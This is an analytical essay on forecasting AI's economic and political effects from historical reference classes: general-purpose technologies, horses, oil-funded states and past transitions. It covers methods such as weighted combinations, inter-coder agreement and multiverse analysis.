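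Since those two studies, others have looked at what happens when people use the tools. A 2025 study of customer-support staff found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark two years after chatbots appeared. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain some of that fall, though the researchers tried to allow for shocks to particular firms.

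By late 2026 few people who followed AI doubted that it was general-purpose. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, even though they expect its effects to arrive slowly.

Membership in the class supports the optimists' case less than it seems to. An AI that replaced most workers would arguably fail the 1998 criterion of Hicksian complementarity, because firms would want less labour. Choosing past cases by that criterion therefore selects only technologies that had the feature people dispute in AI.

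### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. They count even electricity as "normal," so the word does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they treat it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

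Narayanan's World Bank slides separate several stages that people often treat as one. In the slides' example, a language model is a new method, and a code editor built on it is a product. People who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when people reorganise what they do around the new possibilities, for instance by expecting software made for one user. The first stage can move very fast while the last takes decades, as when factories switched to electric motors.

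Slow diffusion protects people because institutions can respond to early failures before many others depend on the technology. One of the essay's examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One problem was that the tool used existing antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, so some of its warnings came after a doctor had already spotted the infection. Hospitals could discover the problem, complain and change their practice while doctors were still making the decisions. If every hospital had handed diagnosis to the tool in the same month, the same error would have done far more harm.

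This mechanism works only if people can see and survive the failures, and adopters are free to stop. Those conditions plausibly hold for hospital software, but they are much less likely to hold when companies or armies fear that a rival will gain an advantage by moving first.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, clarify that "normal" does not mean predictable. They found it strange that many readers moved towards their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed. Their argument was about how societies absorb technology, and one product release is weak evidence about that. For the same reason, critics should not treat one impressive release as a refutation.

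In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) thinks the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes future effects look very different from past ones. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, Kapoor and colleagues added that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, so the updated view doesn't claim that societies will cope just because they always have.

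*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, asks whether developers could build human-level AI without extensive experience of the outside world. If they can't, the slower stages, such as deployment, will limit how fast capability improves. If they can, a very capable system might arrive before most institutions have adapted to a weaker one. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in a test of open-ended AI research. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly because results for one generation of models may soon be out of date.

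### How fast is AI spreading?

Even the internet took an average of six years to reach a country, but chatbots reached most countries within months because people could use them on phones and computers they already owned.

AI use within countries has also grown quickly. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By their comparison, personal computers had reached about 20% of people after three years, and the internet 20% after two. The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary, since language models existed before ChatGPT and personal computers before the IBM model of 1981.

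Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most of these people used AI rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Comin and Mestieri distinguish between a technology's arrival and how intensively people use it. AI arrived far faster than earlier technologies, but its intensity of use in 2024 was much less exceptional. Use has grown since then, but *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a technology scholar's conference remarks published by How to Think About Technology (2026), still describes people taking up generative AI in an ordinary, even boring, way.

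AI could speed up the invention of new technologies as well as their adoption. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI systems doing research produced a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the six years and eight months between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to eight months. Parliaments and courts might not speed up nearly as much. A reform that took five years to pass would then arrive after the equivalent of 50 years of technological progress.

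Kapoor and colleagues think such forecasts neglect bottlenecks. AI might speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will cure nearly all diseases within a few years. But bottlenecks could delay many of AI's benefits more than its dangers, because someone using AI to break into a computer network does not have to wait for a regulator.

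### Workers, soldiers and taxpayers

Slow diffusion gives people time to respond, but they also need enough power for their response to have an effect. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, AI could take away much of that power by making people's work, taxes and military service unnecessary.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A government that needs engineers has a reason to build schools, and a company that needs programmers has a reason to pay them well. Drago and Laine accept that moral change and greater wealth also made states more generous, but they think people underrate these incentives.

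They expect employers to replace office workers from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards:

1. A company gives AI some of the simplest work and hires fewer junior staff.
2. As the systems improve, it stops hiring juniors and begins to lay people off, perhaps during a recession.
3. Managers lose their jobs once AI can coordinate other AI systems.
4. A few companies eventually find that they do better without human executives.

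In Drago and Laine's example, an AI system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The employer then has little reason to pay a person more than about $10,000 for the same work. Laws, unions and cautious managers could slow this considerably. Drago and Laine limit their account to medium and large office-based firms, and call its final stage the most speculative.

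Each of these steps could take years and look like ordinary adoption, so evidence that AI is spreading slowly does not refute the objection about bargaining power. The fall in jobs for young Americans resembles the first step, but it would also fit a normal transition in which the next cohort finds other work, as young women did after telephone companies replaced operators.

A common reply is that people will always want human teachers, nurses and performers. Drago and Laine accept that parents may well want human teachers, but argue that a government has less reason to fund schools if it no longer gains from educated workers. Their argument is weaker for democracies, where parents can vote out a government that closes schools. Rich democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, which shows that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners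 live among workers who support them through taxes and hope to retire themselves, and we have no example of a large industrial democracy in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI could create great abundance and human freedom. But he also thinks its effects could be unlike those of earlier automation, because AI takes over cognitive tasks, can spread globally and matters so much to national security.

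### Horses and the largest changes in history

If AI replaces most labour, the most relevant comparisons may not be on the usual list of technologies. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that general-purpose technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but only gradually. He argues that AI that eventually replaced people in most kinds of work would be closer to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which are roughly the two transitions in Hanson's growth model. Two cases are too few to give a useful failure rate, but they suggest profound change in how people live and govern themselves.

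Horses offer a much bleaker comparison. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that human labour might lose its importance, as horses had lost theirs on farms. According to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines and railways had taken over some of their work. Railways had even created jobs for horses, which carried goods to and from stations. But motor vehicles could do most of the remaining tasks, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were at work.

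An observer in 1900 could have pointed out that horses had stayed in demand through a century of new machines, but that record covered only machines that left horses plenty to do. Clark adds that horses could always have kept their jobs at some "wage", but that wage had fallen too low to pay for their feed. Drago and Laine cite a similar argument by Matthew Barnett about people, who need food and housing however little their work is worth.

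Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines, learn unfamiliar jobs and vote to redistribute income. Economic models also allow outcomes other than a permanent collapse in wages. In simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Drago and Laine cite, wages collapse if machines eventually take over every task, but if automation stops while people still have some tasks to themselves, wages fall sharply and later recover. The horse comparison is therefore useful for showing how demand for labour can reverse, but much less useful for predicting how people would respond.

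### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their revenue without relying on most of their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the "rents," or unearned income, from oil and minerals. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, that government might have similar incentives.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each one from 0 to 10 for democracy and estimated how the score changed with oil exports five years earlier, after adjusting for income, past democracy and other factors. The estimated loss was

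points lost = 0.0346 × oil exports as a percentage of GDP.

At about 45%, the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, this comes to roughly one and a half points. Non-fuel minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people, did not, as the bargaining argument would predict.

Taxes provided more direct but weaker evidence. States that raised a larger share of their revenue through personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and adding taxes to the model shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect. He also notes the view of the scholar John Waterbury that heavy taxes in the Middle East led to revolts but not to democracy.

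Comparing countries can mislead because oil states may have been less democratic for reasons that predate the oil. A fixed-effects model controls for lasting differences between countries by comparing each country with itself over time. When Ross tried one, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this their main criticism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy.

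Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had no strong effect on democracy before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the difference remained in fixed-effects models.

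The dispute shows that long records can mislead. An effect that appeared only when governments began to receive the money was obscured in more than 170 years of data. Two centuries of technologies that required workers could similarly mislead forecasters if AI stops requiring them.

Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects. Ross (2015) concluded in a review that there was robust evidence that petroleum made authoritarian governments last longer, while Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, report large differences between regions and substantial evidence against any political curse. Even if Ross is right, oil seems to keep dictators in power more than it topples democracies. In Ross's 2001 model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800,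 but by only 0.16 points at $8,000. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil, and several of the countries where people use AI most are rich democracies too.

Governments with similar oil income can also treat people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 a person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences partly by how rulers judge the threats to their power. That explanation is less comforting when applied to AI, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers might have less to fear from the public.

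Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A sharp rise in the share from AI companies would be a useful warning, but it would not determine the outcome. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, and its people are among the poorest in the world.

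### Choosing a class that suits the conclusion

The four comparisons lead to very different expectations, and each depends on a claim about AI that people dispute.

| Comparison | Past cases | What it suggests | When it fits AI best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 24 at most, all connected | Slow gains, with severe losses for some groups | People stay necessary for most work |
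| Farming and industry | Two or three | Profound changes in work and government | AI replaces people in most kinds of work |
| Working horses | One | Demand for labour grows, then collapses | AI does nearly every task more cheaply |
| Resource states | Dozens of countries | Governments answer less to the public | States live on AI revenue and need few workers |

It is easy to start with a conclusion and then pick the comparison that supports it. The think tank RAND observes that people already use analogies for AI to justify proposals for governing it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, attributes that essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but people who sell AI or campaign against it can also have reasons to prefer a dramatic comparison, and motives don't show which comparison is right.

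In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people use the term "outside view" for almost anything, including expert opinion, extrapolated trends and the feeling that an idea is too weird. The label gives these methods the good reputation of reference class forecasting without the evidence behind it. He would reserve the term "reference class" for a larger sample of closely similar cases, and call everything else an analogy. By that standard, horses, farming and industry are analogies. Resource states are numerous but differ from AI economies in many ways. General-purpose technologies barely qualify, because they are few and connected to one another.

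Kokotajlo accepts the use of analogies but advises people to name the method they are using, so that others can judge how strongly it supports a conclusion. He also accepts combining several methods, but he denies that forecasting research supports the common habit of adding up estimates with weights chosen by intuition.

The arithmetic shows why the weights deserve suspicion. A forecaster who combines classes multiplies each class's failure rate by its weight and adds the results:

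combined risk = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *w* is a weight, each *r* is a failure rate and the weights add up to 1. In this invented example, failure means that most people permanently lose political influence. Two forecasters agree on every rate and differ only about how similar each class is to AI.

| Class | Failure rate | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
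| General-purpose technologies | 2% | 85% | 40% |
| Farming and industry | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Resource states | 30% | 4% | 25% |
| Horses | 90% | 1% | 15% |
| Combined risk | – | 4.8% | 23.8% |

The second estimate is about five times the first. Even the first forecaster, who gives horses a weight of only 1%, gets almost a fifth of the total risk from them (0.9 of 4.8 percentage points). Small weights on extreme classes greatly affect the estimate, and people's intuitions about small weights are seldom reliable.

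A more transparent method replaces "how similar?" with a question that evidence could answer. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that AI will replace most human work within 50 years. They would then apply the 30% rate for resource states if it does and the 2% rate for general-purpose technologies if it doesn't. The combined risk is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2%, or 10.4%. The rates are still guesses, but someone who disputes the chance of replacement can cite evidence about wages, hiring and what AI systems can do, and both sides can revise their estimates as data come in.

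## How could a fair reference class be built, and what rate would it give?

A forecaster who splits the question this way still needs a failure rate for each branch, and can get one from history only after someone has turned many disputed cases into a count. Two recent attempts to do this for AI are openly informal.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the risk of human extinction from several reference classes, including past inventions that people might reasonably have feared. None of those inventions ended humanity, so the estimate for that class depended only on how many he counted:

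chance of extinction = 1 ÷ (2 + 2 × number of inventions).

This is Laplace's rule with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, instead of one of each. Counting 80 inventions gives about 0.6%, and counting seven gives about 6%, which are roughly the two ends of his range. He calls the choice of inventions subjective, but thinks the exercise is still useful because readers can see which classes someone must rely on to get a high or a low number.

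The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* asks whether the largest technological changes harmed most of the people they first affected. Its author had ChatGPT name the five largest, and it chose farming, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When asked about their near-term impact, ChatGPT listed only benefits. When asked whether there was a plausible case that each had done net harm, it made that case for all five. The author admits that the second question was leading and the sample very small. Changing the question produced nearly opposite accounts of the same five cases, which is a good reason to write the question down before assessing them.

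### The procedure in order

A fairer count would settle as much as possible before anyone looks up an outcome.

1. State the question about AI. "Will humanity survive?" and "Will office workers be poorer in 20 years?" need different outcome variables.
2. Choose the technologies by a rule. Everybody knows how steam turned out, so nobody can choose blind, but a forecaster can adopt a published list whole or draw at random from a long one.
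3. List every society and group that each technology reached, including those that disappeared.
4. Fix the thresholds for failure, the time windows and the causal standard.
5. Give at least two coders the same written rules and the same evidence, and have them judge the cases separately.
6. Let coders answer "unclear" when the evidence is missing or too weak, and "unfinished" when the window has not closed.
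7. Calculate the rate under every defensible combination of the choices that remain.

Even a large research team can easily get the third step wrong. Beheim and colleagues found that the retracted study of moralising gods had given conquered regions the characteristics of their conquerors. In its data, the populations of three regions, including the Deccan in India, jumped from a few thousand to 18–22 million within a century. A catalogue of transitions with the same error would list the Kingdom of Benin as a successful user of the machine gun, although British forces armed with machine guns conquered it in 1897.

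### Measuring agreement between coders

If two careful people disagree about a case, either the rules are vague or the evidence is thin. *Reflective Computing* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which two people who apply the same codebook, or set of written rules, independently arrive at the same scores. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree. But two people who guessed would also agree sometimes, so many researchers use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

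*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders judge 20 transitions and agree on 16, or 80%. If each calls half the cases successes, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa (*κ*) is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the cases get the same code. If each coder calls 18 of the 20 transitions successes, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). The same 80% agreement now gives a kappa of about −0.11, which means the coders agreed less often than expected by chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that this problem became noticeable once more than about 60% of cases fell into one category, and that an alternative statistic, AC1, was much more stable. In *A molecular clock for writing systems* (2026),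 two people coded 40 scripts without knowing their dates and reached an overall kappa of 0.877, but kappa for one feature, curved strokes, was −0.04 even though 92.9% of the codes matched. If coders judge whether humanity survived each technology, they will give the same answer every time, and kappa will be undefined (zero divided by zero). A forecaster should therefore report the raw agreement as well.

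Coders may agree only modestly on historical cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an average Krippendorff's alpha, which works on a similar scale, of 0.45 and 0.51 for two groups of trained people who used the same codebook. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders had agreed with one another, so AI could code hundreds of transitions cheaply.

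*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which used AI models to code countries' histories, warns, however, that models trained on overlapping texts can agree because they share a bias. Those texts contain too much recent, Western and English-language material, and the models probably smooth over contested episodes. This weakness matters a lot for a catalogue built to find forgotten failures, which needs coders to flag those episodes. The paper recommends using AI for a first pass and having experts judge the contested cases.

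Researchers should also measure agreement before the coders compare notes. In *Reflective Computing*, the second coder later judged 49 papers again from the full text. By then this coder had seen both sets of scores for the disputed items, so the study treated the new judgments only as a check on its sources.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Even careful coding leaves some choices open, such as how to treat unclear cases. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes that researchers list the reasonable options at each step, run the analysis for every consistent combination and report all the results.

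Steegen and colleagues tried this on a published finding that women's religiosity varied with their menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, who counted as single and whom to leave out. For the first study, Steegen and colleagues found 120 reasonable combinations of these choices. Only seven gave a statistically significant result like the one originally reported. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result, and much depended on how to classify women who said they were dating or involved with only one partner. A clearer question about relationship status would have removed that ambiguity, so the method also showed what to fix.

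A specification curve shows the results of this kind of exercise in a graph. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) describe three steps: identify the reasonable versions of an analysis, plot their results in order of size with the choices behind each one, and test whether the results as a whole could be due to chance. Their 2015 working paper applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 versions, the estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 versions were statistically significant.

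For the third step, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times and repeated the whole analysis each time, which showed how the curve would look if names had no effect. The first two steps still work for general-purpose technologies, but nobody can do the third convincingly, because societies did not get these technologies at random.

These methods are still needed when one version is fixed in advance. Steegen and colleagues point out that an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary if the researcher commits to it beforehand. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest committing to the full set of versions instead. The methods are still in use, and *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) offers a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines.

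### Seven transitions as an illustration

The table applies the procedure to seven transitions. The codes are only illustrative, because one coder assigned them in a single reading of the evidence. The cases are also familiar, which breaks the rule about choosing technologies without regard to their outcomes.

Adopters fail the average-welfare test if their life expectancy or real income is lower at the end of the window than at the start, and the technology probably made that fall at least twice as likely. They succeed if neither measure fell, so success doesn't show that the technology improved welfare. The worst-affected group must make up at least 1% of a society that the technology reached. It fails if half its members die or its income falls by a tenth, under the same causal standard. If the cause of a fall is doubtful, the result is unclear.

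| Transition and start date | Humanity alive today | Adopters' average welfare after 50 years | Adopters' average welfare after 200 years | Worst-affected group after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming in Central Europe, about 5500 BC | Success | Unclear: dates of skeletons too rough | Failure: smaller bodies, more childhood illness | Unclear: pace of foragers' decline unknown |
| Ocean-going ships, 1492 | Success | Unclear: patchy income data | Unclear: Dutch and English gained, Spain probably did not | Failure: peoples of the Caribbean and Mexico |
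| Printing, 1450 | Success | Unclear: patchy income data | Unclear: wages fell, probably because populations recovered from plague | Unclear: scribes too few to count, little evidence on others |
| Steam and the factory system, 1769 | Success | Success: British wages up about 12% | Success | Failure: hand spinners |
| Electricity, 1882 | Success | Success | Unfinished | Unclear: the Great Depression hides the effect |
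| Internal combustion engine, 1908 | Success | Success | Unfinished | Unclear: Southern tenants lost farms, but some found better pay |
| Computers, 1971 | Success | Success | Unfinished | Unclear: local losses, but of disputed size |

The case in the last row is unclear despite plenty of data. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) summarises two studies of industrial robots, which depend on computers. In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.25–0.5%. In Germany, each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but service jobs made up for the loss.

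Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found a similar mixture in American payrolls. Between 1978 and 1998, firms founded before 1978 lost 5.69 million jobs, while newer firms added 43.13 million. These figures track firms, not people, so they can't show whether the workers who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Esposito and Zhang also note that payroll statistics record losses promptly and new kinds of work late, so someone classifying the computer transition in the early 1980s would have seen clearer evidence of harm than of benefit.

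Each way of handling the unclear cases gives a different success rate. The 200-year row leaves out the three unfinished cases.

| Outcome | Successes, failures, unclear | Rate if unclear cases are failures | Rate if they are left out | Rate if they are successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity alive today | 7, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adopters' welfare after 50 years | 4, 0, 3 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
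| Adopters' welfare after 200 years | 1, 1, 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Worst-affected group after 50 years | 0, 2, 5 | 0% | 0% | 71% |

The success rate therefore ranges from 0% to 100% even though the cases and codes stay the same. If the unfinished cases could also turn out to be either successes or failures, the range for 200 years would widen from 25–75% to 14–86%. One failure is also contested, because ancestry may explain part of the difference between the farmers' bodies and the foragers'. Changing its code to "unclear" would raise the top of the range from 75% to 100%.

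The 100% success rate for humanity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even seven independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 35%.

### Which choice moves the rate most?

The table has 12 versions of the rate, one for each combination of four outcomes and three treatments of unclear cases. Repeating the calculation with only the four modern technologies, which match Jovanovic and Rousseau's short list, brings the total to 24. To compare how much each choice affects the rate, a forecaster can vary one choice while holding the other two fixed, note the gap between the highest and lowest rates, and average those gaps across all combinations of the other two.

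| Choice | Average gap in the success rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome and unit judged | 76 percentage points |
| Treatment of unclear cases | 30 points |
| Seven technologies or four | 16 points |

The first choice affects the rate most, partly because it has more options. It would still have a much larger effect than the others if its only options were the survival of humanity and the fate of the worst-affected group. The list of technologies matters less on average, but in some cases it changes the rate enormously. With unclear cases coded as failures, cutting the list to four technologies raises the 200-year success rate from 25% to 100%, but that 100% is based on steam alone because the other three cases are unfinished.

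Fourteen of the 24 versions give a success rate of 100%, and four give 0%. Six of the 14 define success as the survival of humanity, which gives 100% whichever list is used and however unclear cases are treated. The majority at 100% therefore doesn't show that adaptation is perfect under most reasonable methods. Adding another test that every transition passes would increase that majority without adding evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues leave out redundant versions for a similar reason.

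Averaging all 24 rates would also be a mistake, because they measure four outcomes that bear on different questions about AI. These methods are meant to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, and the choice between extinction and wages isn't arbitrary. The forecaster should choose one outcome and report only its range. For average welfare after 50 years, that would be 57–100% on the long list and 100% on the short one.

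More research would help most with the unclear cases. Beheim and colleagues tried three standard treatments of missing data: leaving out the unknown cases, filling them in at the rate found among the known ones, and treating both answers as equally likely. For the worst-affected groups, the first two give 0% and the third gives 36% (2.5 of 7). None of these treatments can replace finding out what happened to the families who left Southern farms.

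### The worst-affected group almost always fails

Judging a transition by its worst-affected group makes failure likely by construction, because one bad result outweighs any number of good ones. If each group has a chance *q* of doing well and the groups are independent, the chance that all *k* of them do well is

*q*^*k*.

If each group has a 90% chance of passing, a transition with three groups passes 73% of the time, one with seven passes 48% and one with 20 passes 12%. A historian who studies a transition more closely and finds more groups will therefore tend to make it look worse, even though what happened to people is the same. This affects recent transitions most because they have better records.

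The mechanisation of cotton counts as a failure if judged by its worst-affected group, but judging all seven groups listed earlier gives a less extreme answer. By about 1820, two had gained (mill owners and buyers of cloth) and three had lost. Handloom weavers were perhaps back where they started, and mill workers barely existed as a group in 1770, so both are unclear. The success rate is 29% if the unclear groups count as failures and 57% if they count as successes.

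A forecaster who counts people instead of groups should assign each person to the group that matters most to their livelihood. Otherwise almost everyone could be counted as a cloth buyer, and the rate could come close to 100%.

The fate of the worst-affected group still deserves its own column, because gains elsewhere can't make up for a people's destruction. A forecaster has to use the same general categories and minimum size every time to make that column comparable across transitions. Without a minimum, even the switch to dial telephones would count as a failure.
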